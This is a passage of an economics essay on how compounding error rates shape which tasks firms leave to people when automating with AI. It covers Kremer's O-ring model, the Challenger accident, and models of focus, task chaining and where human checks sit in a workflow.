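# Which Tasks Keep Humans in the Loop When Failure Costs Compound

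## How small error rates compound, and what keeping a person in the loop means

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a machine will take over. The question is harder when the tasks depend on one another, because one mistake can spoil the rest of the work. A firm that uses artificial intelligence (AI) for such work has to choose which tasks to hand over and which to leave to people. Leaving people some part in the process is usually called keeping a "human in the loop", and much of its appeal is the hope that the person will stop the worst errors. That hope combines two separate questions, which tasks a firm will leave to people and whether those are the tasks where a mistake does the most damage.

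### Kremer's production function

Much of the economic work on the first question goes back to a paper about poor countries. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, wanted to explain how small differences in workers' skill could go with enormous differences in wages and output. He proposed a production function, a formula that relates what a firm puts in to what it can expect to get out:

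E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

E(y) is expected output, k is the firm's capital (the exponent α sets how much capital matters), n is the number of tasks, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly. The relevant part here is the bracket, where each q is the quality of one task, meaning the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker does that task. Because the qualities are multiplied together, one task with a quality of zero reduces output to zero, however well the others are done. From here on, "O-ring production function" means any formula that multiplies the qualities of all tasks in this way to get output.

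A quality of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%, or one who always does it slightly badly, so the product always keeps 95% of its value. The firms in Kremer's model value the two equally because they are risk-neutral and consider only the average. Ignoring the difference is harmless in a theory of wages, but the difference matters a good deal when the subject is disasters.

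The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. O-rings are the rubber rings that sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster and found that none of the shuttle's thousands of other parts had contributed. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at the next coldest launch, and cold rubber springs back slowly. The rings probably didn't spring back fast enough to keep the joint sealed as it opened at ignition, and hot gas got through.

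### The arithmetic, and the assumption under it

If a process needs every step to go right, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance of overall success is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Chance that one step succeeds | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
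| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Collins (2013) points out in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* that if a firm's product depends on ten tasks in a row, each done right 95% of the time, the firm gets only 60% of the output of a flawless one. Nine perfect workers and a tenth who fails half the time produce half the output. Kremer notes that a waiter's work can be described as one task at 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving, collecting the bill) at about 0.99 each, and the overall success rate is about the same. Dividing the same work into finer steps therefore adds no risk, although adding new ways to ruin the product does.

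The table also assumes, as Kremer does, that different workers' mistakes are independent. If all 100 steps instead shared the same cause of failure, so that either all went right or all went wrong, the process would succeed 99% of the time rather than 37%.

Researchers now test this arithmetic mainly on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by choosing and taking one action after another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed agents' results on 170 mostly technical tasks from the research organisation METR. He found that a model with a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted the results about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing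 a two-hour task. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate probably falls as an agent gets further into a task, rather than staying constant.

The data may not be able to show that either version is right. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce exactly the curve that others had read as a falling rate. Tasks in which the rate rises can produce it too. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps made the models worse at the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The task was artificial, and much of the effect seems to have come from longer lists in the prompt. Still, the result weakens the assumption that each step has a fixed success rate that can be measured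 in isolation and then multiplied.

Recovery matters too, since a process can survive an error that somebody notices and repairs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated one has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never recover, about 10% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the figure is about 60%. The inputs are invented, but the gap shows how much the outcome can depend on noticing errors rather than avoiding them.

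Backups, by contrast, are more reliable when their failures are independent. Kremer notes that his main function does not fit a backup such as a second pilot, who adds less the better the first pilot is. Two safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but as often as one time in 100 if the same problem causes both to fail.

Challenger had a backup of this kind. Each joint had a second O-ring behind the first, and in 1980 NASA classified the joint as redundant. But pressure at ignition bent the joint open, which widened the gap at the first ring and could also lift the second off its seat. According to the Presidential Commission, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted this only after further tests in 1982, and dropped the redundant classification that December. A person who checks a machine's work is also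 a backup, and adds most when the person's mistakes have different causes from the machine's.

### Multiplying tasks and adding them

Suppose a firm can raise the quality of one task from 0.90 to 0.99. If the qualities of its other tasks multiply to 0.5, the improvement adds 0.045 to output, measured as a share of full value. If the others multiply to 0.95, the same improvement adds 0.086. Such tasks are called quality complements because doing one better raises the value of doing the others better. Kremer used this property to explain why firms with good workers bid the most for more of them. O-ring models of automation also start from it, because a machine that does some tasks well changes what the remaining tasks are worth.

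This effect disappears in a model that adds tasks up. If ten tasks have equal weight, the same improvement adds 0.009 to output however well or badly the other nine go. If one of the ten fails completely, output falls by a tenth instead of to zero. Some work fits this model, such as a clerk's job of answering letters, where one bad reply doesn't spoil the other nine.

Exposure scores, the numbers behind many headlines about AI and jobs, add tasks up in this way. The best-known set comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou and co-authors, *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations as exposed if a tool built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By that measure, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half, as recounted in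 *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). Readers of the headlines tend to miss that exposure in this sense covers assistance as well as replacement.

Economists were splitting jobs into tasks before these scores existed. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) traces the approach to Autor, Levy and Murnane, who sorted tasks into routine and non-routine, and to Acemoglu and Restrepo, who modelled output as the result of many tasks divided between workers and capital. Models in that tradition can allow for tasks that depend on each other, but the scores mostly do not, and several economists think this omission is serious. Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argue that two jobs with identical scores can face opposite risks of displacement. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, conclude that the scores overstate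 displacement when tasks are complements. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that the order of tasks in a workflow matters as well as the share that AI can do.

The scores themselves also vary with the model that assigns them. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer AI models applied the 2023 rubric, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work. The disagreement about supervisory jobs matters because many plans for safe automation turn workers into supervisors.

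A task can be easy to automate, and score as highly exposed, even if a mistake in it would be ruinous. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) tries to account for this with an index that combines a rating of what AI can do with a rating of business risk. If the risk is high enough, the index rules out automation whatever the capability. But researchers wrote that rule into the index, so it is weak evidence of how firms behave.

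### Errors that multiply and losses that grow

So far "compounding" has meant error rates multiplying along a process, which makes a failure more likely. People also use the word for a loss that grows, because an error goes unnoticed while other work builds on it or because a firm copies it many times before anyone looks. This kind of compounding makes a failure more damaging. A long chain of trivial steps can fail often with little loss, while a rare error in a single very reliable step can cause a very large one if the output reaches every customer.

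Copying a document also copies its errors. Suppose a firm sends 10,000 letters to customers, each with a 1% chance of containing a serious error. If someone writes each letter separately and the errors are independent, about 100 letters will be wrong, and almost never more than 150. If the firm instead writes one template and sends it 10,000 times, a manager who looks only at the average error rate will see no change, but there is now a 99% chance that no letters are wrong and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

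The best evidence here on unnoticed errors comes from Wang and colleagues, who had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the larger of their two collections, the error typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and a further 67% of the run passed before the failure showed. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record already contained something that contradicted the error, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover. Nearly all the runs took place in closed test settings, so the study tracks how errors spread through agents' plans and notes, but not how large the losses outside those settings might become.

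One of Kremer's results may not hold when early errors are hidden. In a version of his model where tasks happen in sequence, the most skilled workers end up at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he added the face and hands. This assumes workers can spot a defective item and stop working on it. If nobody can see a flaw in the canvas, it wastes Rembrandt's time as well as his assistants'.

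A larger problem with using the O-ring function to think about catastrophe is that quality cannot fall below zero, so the worst a mistake can do is make the product worthless. Suppose two tasks each fail 1% of the time in making something worth $1,000. Failure in the first wastes only the product, at an average cost of $10 per attempt, while failure in the second also does $10 million of damage elsewhere, which raises the average cost to $100,010. Both tasks enter the function with a quality of 0.99, so a firm guided by it would put the same effort into each.

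A tail loss is a rare loss far larger than the value of the output that caused it. The Challenger accident was one, and the Rogers Commission's report on it opens with the names of the seven crew members who died. The O-ring production function therefore cannot measure the loss from the accident it is named after. One can add a term for the damage, but then it matters how much of that damage the firm has to pay for.

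### Four things a person in the loop may be doing

"Human in the loop" covers several arrangements that protect against errors to very different degrees. In the simplest, the machine handles other steps while a person does the task, so its quality depends on that person.

A person may instead check each output. From here on, a check means a point where a person examines AI output and can reject it before work continues. Its value depends on the catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that the person detects. Suppose a machine gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and a person after every step catches 80% of the faults and has them repaired. Each step then comes out right 99.8% of the time, and the whole process succeeds 82% of the time, up from 37%. This calculation assumes that the person stays equally alert through all 100 checks.

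Checking also takes time, which better AI may not reduce. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) divides the human time in a task into doing the work and evaluating it, and assumes that advances in AI reduce only the first. If that assumption holds, it is one reason people might remain in a process long after they have stopped doing most of the work.

Watching a process and stepping in when needed is a different job, because the process keeps running unless the person acts. The person has to notice that something is wrong, often without a set time to check. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people oversaw an AI agent writing software. They felt confident but missed defects with no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a fault.

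Finally, a person may only sign off, giving formal approval under their own name whether or not they have examined the work. Sign-off settles who is responsible, but it stops an error only if the person approving has the relevant facts and uses them. In the shuttle program, approval could go ahead without those facts. After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a main O-ring by 0.053 inches, the worst damage seen in that type of joint on a recovered booster, but nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight.

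## Which tasks the models leave to people

If tasks are separate, a firm can automate each one that a machine does better or more cheaply than a person. When the tasks' qualities multiply, this approach can go badly wrong, because a worker who gives up one task has more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb built the model in *O-Ring Automation* around this point, and it changes which tasks a firm should keep in human hands.

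### Fixed time and the focus mechanism

A job in their model consists of several tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities, as in Kremer's function. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among them. The firm can also rent a machine for any task, which does it at a set quality and takes up none of the worker's time. Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla describe the model with n tasks, h hours of working time, and a worker whose quality on a task is a times the hours spent on it. If the firm hands k tasks to machines of quality θ, and the worker divides the hours evenly among the rest, then

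output = θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

Each additional machine adds another factor of θ to the product and frees worker time for every remaining manual task, which raises the quality of those tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this second effect the focus mechanism.

In an illustration with invented numbers, an engineer who designs balconies has three tasks: calculating the load, drawing the plans, and settling the design with the client. The engineer has one unit of time, and the quality of each task equals the time spent on it. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 0.9, for a rent of 0.3.

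| Tasks done by machine | Engineer's quality on each remaining task | Output | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.225 | −0.075 |
| Two | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Three | – | 0.729 | −0.171 |

In the example, one machine raises output sixfold but loses money because the rent is higher than the gain, while two machines are profitable. A manager who tried one and gave up after the loss would never find the profitable arrangement. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and it can make firms change abruptly even when machines improve smoothly. The firm in the example should automate nothing when machine quality is 0.79 and two tasks at once when it reaches 0.80. Automating exactly one task is never profitable, even with a perfect machine.

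A third machine lowers output from 0.81 to 0.729, because it does the last task worse than the engineer, who reaches a quality of 1.00 with nothing else to do. The choice to automate that task therefore depends on how the machine compares with a person who can give it their full attention. A manager who instead compared the machine with the engineer's current work would automate the task by mistake, since the engineer's quality on it is only 0.33 when juggling all three.

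The table leaves out the engineer's wage, which the firm saves only if it automates everything. At a rent of 0.3 this makes no difference, since three machines lose money anyway. If the rent fell to 0.05, full automation would bring in 0.579 after rent, and keeping the engineer would bring in 0.71 before the wage. The firm would then drop the engineer if the wage were above 0.131, even though the engineer does the task better. Imas and Shukla emphasize this saving, pointing out that a $10 million investment in automating one task is far more attractive when it is the only task left in a job than when 19 others remain. They therefore worry more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants. So focus helps the person most on the last human task, which is also where the firm saves most by removing the person.

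Until that happens, the remaining work becomes more valuable. When the engineer does everything by hand, raising the quality of one task by 0.1 adds 0.011 to output. With two tasks automated, the same improvement adds 0.081. The remaining task is now a bottleneck task, meaning that its quality limits the value of the whole output. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason. Kremer described the reverse effect, in which halving the quality of everyone's work in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, reduces both production and the gain from extra skill in every other task by 75%.

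### Does freeing up time improve the rest of the work?

These results depend on how much better people do a task when they have more time for it, and the formula assumes that extra time helps more than it can in most jobs. Doubling the engineer's hours, with all three tasks manual, would multiply output by eight. A machine with a quality of just 0.15, less than half the engineer's 0.33, would raise output by taking over one task. At the other extreme, an engineer might do each task at 0.95 however many hours were available. Output with all three tasks manual would then be 0.857. Giving a task to a machine of quality 0.9 would reduce output, so the firm would automate only to save on wages.

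The best direct evidence comes from supermarket checkouts. Png (2021) ran a field experiment in which cashiers rotated between ordinary checkouts, where they scanned goods and took payment, and checkouts where they only scanned. At the ordinary checkouts, cashiers who scanned faster took payment more slowly, which suggests that the two tasks drew on the same effort. Cashiers scanned 10% faster when they didn't also have to take payment. Png rules out learning, less switching between tasks and differences in shirking as explanations, and a later account of the experiment, *Automation Enables Specialization*, also rules out customers sorting themselves between checkouts. This is good evidence that relieving people of one task helps them with another, but the gain was in speed, while the focus mechanism is about quality. Scanning groceries is also very different from the kind of judgment that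 firms say they are keeping people for.

Firms also provide some indirect evidence. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) summarises results from Hampole and co-authors, who found that higher average exposure to AI reduces a firm's demand for labour, but that exposure concentrated in a few tasks can increase it, as workers move to the tasks that remain. The focus mechanism would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler one in which AI makes a firm's product cheaper, the firm sells more, and it needs more people for whatever AI can't do.

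### When tasks come in order

The O-ring function gives the same output in whatever order the tasks happen. In Kremer's sequential version, where the most skilled workers end up at the late stages, the order is what drives the result. Each stage takes in a half-finished good from the stage before, and the worker either completes the step or destroys the good. If p is the price of the good when it leaves a stage, a worker who succeeds with probability q earns

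wage = q × (price after this stage) − (price after the previous stage)

The good's price rises with every stage, so a given improvement in reliability is worth more later on. Suppose one worker succeeds 99% of the time and another 90%, and the good is worth $100 after an early stage and $1,000 after a late one. If the less reliable worker has the late stage, swapping the two raises their combined earnings by ($1,000 − $100) × (0.99 − 0.90), or $81. Such a swap is profitable whenever the less reliable worker has the later stage, so in equilibrium reliability rises from stage to stage. Costinot, Vogel and Wang (2011), in *An Elementary Theory of Global Supply Chains*, found the same pattern in a model of countries, where those that make fewer mistakes specialise in later stages.

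The argument ranks workers only by how rarely they make mistakes, so it does not predict that people will keep the final steps. If a machine is more reliable than a person, the same swap puts the machine at the end and the person at the beginning. The neighbouring steps can matter as well. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm may give AI a step, even though people do it better, because AI already does the steps around it.

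### Learning, coordination and supervision

Gans and Goldfarb treat a worker's skill as given, so that quality depends only on time. Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* drops that assumption. Doing one task makes a person better at related ones, and Trammell calls a cluster of tasks linked by strong learning effects a workflow. Automating the first few tasks in a workflow has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks machines can't do. The engineer might still draw some plans, for example, because drawing them improves conversations with clients. Once machines can do the rest of the workflow, workers no longer need this practice, so the firm adopts the automation fully and output jumps.

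Both theories predict slow starts and sudden changes, but they differ on what happens in between. If the obstacle is bundled adoption, the firm hasn't rented the machine yet, whereas if it is learning, the firm may already have the machine while people still do the task by hand. An observer could tell the two apart by looking at how workers spend their time.

A firm that ignores the learning effect may also erode the skills it relies on. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues) models an economy where workers learn skills from the tasks they perform before some of them become managers. If the capacity for learning is high, the economy can settle into either of two long-run states, one with more learning than the other, and cheaper technology has opposite effects in the two. The focus mechanism gives current engineers more time for the hardest task, but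 it is less clear where future engineers will learn to do it.

Coordination can also change the prediction. In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) model a firm that makes two decisions. Their running example is a shop that chooses what to recommend to a customer and what to stock. In a modular firm, each decision has some value even if the other goes wrong, while a non-modular firm gets a larger payoff, but only when both are right.

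Before AI, the shop recommends its most popular product to everyone, and the stock manager plans for that. AI can identify which product suits each customer, which makes the recommendations better but harder for the stock manager to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct recommendation is worth 3 and matching stock is worth 2 in the modular firm, while both together are worth 8 in the non-modular firm. Suppose also that the popular product is the right one half the time and that messages between the two managers cost nothing.

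| | No AI | AI, managers don't communicate | AI, managers communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular firm | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Non-modular firm | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The non-modular firm gains the most from AI when there is communication, but nothing without it, because its stock doesn't match any of the AI's better recommendations. A firm can therefore have a sound reason to leave a decision to a person, even when a machine is better at it, if other parts of the firm need that decision to be predictable. This reason lasts only until the firm finds another way to coordinate, and Agrawal and colleagues note that a machine's predictions are easier to communicate than a manager's hunches.

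*O-Ring Automation* also assumes that machines need no supervision, which seems inconsistent with how people use current AI. In *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026), instructing a tool and reviewing its work takes time that the worker would otherwise spend on their own tasks. Once the tool is good enough to justify that time, the worker does best to use it for part of the work, and hands everything over only at some higher level of capability. The gap between those two levels is widest in rigid jobs, where doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another or where workers can't easily shift their effort. Koren and colleagues give medicine, law and aviation as examples.

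In the balcony example, if supervising each machine takes a small share of the engineer's time, the engineer can no longer give the last manual task full attention. Leaving rent aside, once that share exceeds 5% per machine, output is highest when machines do all three tasks and the engineer only supervises. Supervision has then used up the advantage the engineer had from focusing on one task, so a person can stay in the process without doing any of the tasks.

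Li and colleagues model how accurate a machine a firm should buy for a single task. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more. The firm stops paying for improvements when the next one costs more than the labour it saves, and people handle the remaining uncertainty. Applying the model to 420 visual tasks, they estimate that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for such tasks, mostly through partial automation. When many firms share one AI service, each bears less of the development cost, and those that adopt it typically leave only a small part of the task to people. Firms that rent a general-purpose model are closer to that situation than to building their own system.

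Economists disagree about whether partial automation can last. Li and colleagues think it often can. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive conditions under which an economy ends up partly or fully automated. Even on the way to full automation, the share of tasks that people do eventually shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, expects almost the opposite of what a bottleneck theory predicts for the very long run. Fortune (2026) reports that in his model of a world with artificial general intelligence, machines take over all the tasks that growth depends on. People keep work such as live performance, which growth doesn't depend on and which takes a lot of computing power to replicate. Restrepo's view and the bottleneck theory are compatible if they describe different periods. People keep doing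 a bottleneck task while machines do it badly, but firms also have the most reason to keep trying to automate essential tasks.

### A bottleneck task is not always a dangerous one

The balcony example so far shows how many tasks stay with the engineer but not which, because the machine is equally good at all three. In practice, machines are better at some tasks than others. If the machine calculates loads at a quality of 0.95, draws plans at 0.90 and deals with clients at 0.60, output is highest when the engineer deals with clients, at 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. If the engineer calculated the loads instead, output would be only 0.90 × 0.60, or 0.54.

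A mistake with the client loses a commission, but the balcony can collapse if the calculation is wrong. Say a perfect design is worth $10,000, and one commission in 2,000 ends in a collapse that does $10 million of damage because the machine got the load wrong. That is an average of $5,000 of damage per commission. If the engineer handles the client and the machine does the calculation, each commission produces $8,550 worth of design and $5,000 of expected damage, for a net of $3,550. If the engineer does the calculation instead, each commission produces $5,400 worth of design and no damage from this source, assuming a fully focused engineer never gets the load wrong. The engineer should therefore do the calculation when everyone's losses are counted, although comparing the qualities alone would favor having the engineer talk to the client.

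The engineer is assigned to the client because of the machine's 0.60, which doesn't measure what happens when a task fails. A bottleneck task, where the machine is poor compared with a person giving it full attention, is therefore not necessarily a dangerous one, where failure can cause a tail loss. Kremer's late-stage result comes closer to putting the most reliable worker where mistakes are expensive, but it counts only the value of the lost design, not the losses from a collapse.

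The tasks left to people may overlap with the most dangerous ones for two reasons. First, unusual cases are often hard for machines, and when those cases are also the ones that can end in disaster, a firm that keeps people on the hard cases protects against the worst errors without intending to. Second, firms may require more accuracy on dangerous tasks. Li and colleagues asked workers and experts how accurate each task needs to be. If the respondents set higher standards for dangerous tasks, machines will have more trouble meeting them and people will keep more of the work. But this second effect holds only to the extent that whoever sets the standard considers the damage an error could do.

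Average success rates can also hide the problem. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) points out that when companies automate internal reviews, success on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average to handle. A machine that completes 90% of cases may still leave people with half the labour. The cases it completes can also include the few where a mistake would do the most harm, and no person will see those unless the machine flags them.

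### What the theory leaves open

Even if the models correctly predict which task is left to people, they don't predict how many people will do it. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (July 2026), starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if 90% of a job is automated, everyone does the other 10%. Gans replies that this depends partly on demand. The balcony engineer with two machines produces about 22 times as much as before. If lower prices and better designs bring in ten times as much business, the firm still needs fewer than half as many engineers.

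Gans also cautions that firms redraw jobs, which changes the list of tasks. In his example, a hospital where AI starts to read scans could combine the radiologist's remaining work, such as advising other doctors, with monitoring the AI, or it could give the monitoring to a separate specialist. Both arrangements keep a person in the loop, but in the first, the person monitoring the AI also sees what happens when doctors act on its answers. According to *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, another of Gans's 2026 papers, automation tends to split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can widen it when running the machine takes knowledge that the worker already has.

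Some reasons for automating a task have little to do with how well machines do it. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans considers hourly workers who spend extra time on tasks they enjoy. An employer can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop workers from exceeding it, so it may automate the enjoyable ones to keep workers from spending too long on them. For example, a firm has one more reason to automate load calculations if its engineers love doing them.

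A more basic objection is that the task may be the wrong unit of analysis. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists is growing even though, as far as he can tell, nobody has identified a task at which they beat AI. He suspects that most people would deny that their own job is a set of well-defined tasks and would accept that description only for jobs they understand less well. A defender of the O-ring models can answer that radiologists must do some valuable task that nobody has written down. That may be true, but if economists can add a hidden task whenever people stay in a job, the theory can explain any outcome. To test it, they have to list the tasks and measure how well machines do them before looking at where people remain. Gans asks for roughly this kind of data, including the time spent on each task before and after adoption and the quality of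 the tasks that remain.

The models do make predictions that such data could contradict:

- People stay on the tasks where their focused work most exceeds the machine's, whatever a failure there would cost. If they cluster instead on dangerous tasks that machines already do well, something outside these models is keeping them there.
- Firms automate several connected tasks at once, after a period in which better machines change little.
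- Workers who hand over some tasks spend longer on those they keep and make fewer mistakes in them.
- Where workers can spot defects before passing work on, the late and expensive stages go to whoever makes fewer mistakes, which may be the machine.
- Partial use of AI lasts longer in rigid work such as medicine and aviation than in flexible office work.

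## Where in a workflow a person checks the machine

A firm that hands tasks to a machine must also decide when someone will check the results. Gans and Goldfarb can ignore this decision because the machines in their model need no supervision. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, human attention is the only cost of using AI, so a firm saves money by checking less often. The saving can be large enough that the firm gives AI a step its staff do better.

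### One check at the end of a chain

In the model, work is a fixed sequence of steps, and the product is finished only when every step is complete. Each step is manual, augmented or automated. A person does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the result to another AI step without a person checking it first.

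A run of automated steps therefore has to end in an augmented one. Together they form an AI chain, in which AI does consecutive steps and a person checks only the last. The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, the data scientist checks the draft report but not the data or the analysis behind it.

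When the check finds a fault, the AI starts the chain again, and it keeps trying until a result passes. If t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt, and each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right, then

expected human time = t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

An AI that gets the whole chain right one time in four needs four attempts on average, so the person spends 4t checking them. The success rates multiply as they do in Kremer's function, except that a failure now takes up the person's time instead of reducing output. Under the model's assumptions, t depends only on the last step. Checking a report takes the same time whether the AI only wrote it or also found the data, so a longer chain leads to more failed attempts but doesn't make each check take longer.

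The paper works through an example with three steps, measured in arbitrary units of time:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step goes to whoever does it more cheaply, people do the first two, AI does the third, and the total cost is 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If AI does all three as a chain, the total cost is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 15.6.

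### Why a step that people do better can lose its human

The second step looks like a poor choice for automation. A person finishes it in 6 units, while the AI fails at it 70% of the time. Chaining only the second and third steps would take 14.8 units, compared with 10.4 if a person did the second and AI did the third.

AI does the first step well, but checking the result takes 25 units of time, as long as doing the step by hand. The firm can skip that check only if AI also does the next step, because work in the model can go unchecked only inside a chain. So the firm gives AI the second step to connect the first to the third, and accepts more failed attempts because skipping the check saves 25 units.

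The paper proves a general version of this result. No matter how much better than AI a person is at a step, the cheapest arrangement gives that step to AI for some costs of the neighboring steps. Once AI has the step, making AI more reliable at that step or its neighbors never moves the step back to the person. Both results assume the rest of the workflow stays fixed.

In the example, the chain saves so much time because the step that goes unchecked is the one that takes longest to check. Skipping that check is harmless only if the person at the end can spot whatever went wrong at the beginning.

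The order of the steps can also decide whether a firm uses AI at all. Suppose a job has two steps that AI handles fairly well (each takes 8 units by hand or 6 to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time) and two like the difficult second step above. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the job takes 28 units. If the two easier steps are adjacent, AI can do them as a chain in 12.2 units instead of 16, and the job takes 24.2. A score that counts exposed tasks would be the same for both jobs.

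A person's involvement in a step can also end abruptly. In another of the paper's examples, a difficult step comes before an easy one, and the AI gradually improves at both. For a long time the person does the difficult step by hand and checks the AI's work on the easy one. When the AI's success rate on the difficult step reaches about 42%, the firm switches to a chain, and the person stops doing that step and doesn't check it either, although the AI still gets it wrong more often than right.

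Over a longer period, the firm in the model can also redesign jobs, and it pays workers according to the skills their jobs require. Someone who checks a chain needs only the skill to judge its last output, so the firm could replace the data scientist with a lower-paid employee who can assess a report but couldn't have done the analysis. This is a pure saving in the model, which assumes that the lower-paid employee also catches every fault. In practice, someone who can't do an analysis seems less likely to notice its faults.

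### Do real workflows look like this?

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* tests three predictions on two sets of data. One covers 872 occupations in the US Labor Department's task catalogue. The economists identified which tasks people do with AI from the Economic Index, in which Anthropic matches millions of conversations with its chatbot Claude to tasks in the catalogue. The catalogue doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put them in order.

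The other set covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, from the American Productivity & Quality Center. Working groups of practitioners listed the steps, generally in the order people perform them. The economists labeled each step by matching its wording to the most similar task in the occupational catalogue.

| Prediction | Occupations (order from a language model) | Business processes (order from practitioners) |
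|---|---|---|
| AI steps come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance | Average run of 1.16 steps, longer than chance |
| A step is more likely to use AI if the one beside it does | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely | Too few comparable steps to test |
| Scattering the steps that suit AI reduces its use | No detectable effect | AI use lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scatter |

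The runs averaged 1.45 steps, so at least 55% of them were a single step, and long chains were rare in these data. The effect of neighboring steps is more substantial, given that people used Claude for only about 13% of all the tasks. The estimate comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations, and it is 11 points before the economists adjust for differences between kinds of work. A step two places away makes almost no difference.

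The evidence that AI is used less when the steps suited to it are scattered has weakened. The February 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* reported that AI did a substantially lower share of steps in occupations where AI-suited steps were more scattered. The October version finds no clear effect in occupations but does find one in business processes, and it attributes the difference to the order of steps being better recorded in processes. That is plausible, but only 4% of the process steps have a label showing AI use, and all of those labels come from matching text. Two neighboring steps with similar wording could get their labels from the same task, which would by itself create some runs of AI-labeled steps.

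The order from GPT-5-mini has a similar problem, because the model may put tasks next to each other when they sound alike. Tasks that sound alike tend to suit AI equally well, so runs could appear even if nobody works in that order. To test the method, the economists shuffled the steps of 345 documented processes and asked the model to restore the order. It put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, versus 50% by chance, and restored 24% of the processes exactly. When the economists kept only tasks that workers perform often, the runs were still longer than in the average shuffled version in 11 of 12 samples, but clearly longer in only four.

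A more basic limitation is that none of these tests measures whether anyone checked the AI's work. The Claude data can show that people used AI for two neighboring tasks, but not whether anyone read the first result before using it in the second. A worker who checked every step would produce the same data. People might also use AI for neighboring tasks because learning to use Claude for one leads them to try it on the next. The paper describes its results as associations rather than causal effects, and they are better evidence that AI use clusters than that firms are removing checks.

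### When the check misses faults

The model has two assumptions that favor long chains: the person at the end catches every fault, and the only consequence of a failure is another attempt. Dropping them changes the three-step example substantially. The calculation below uses the paper's times and success rates but does not come from the paper.

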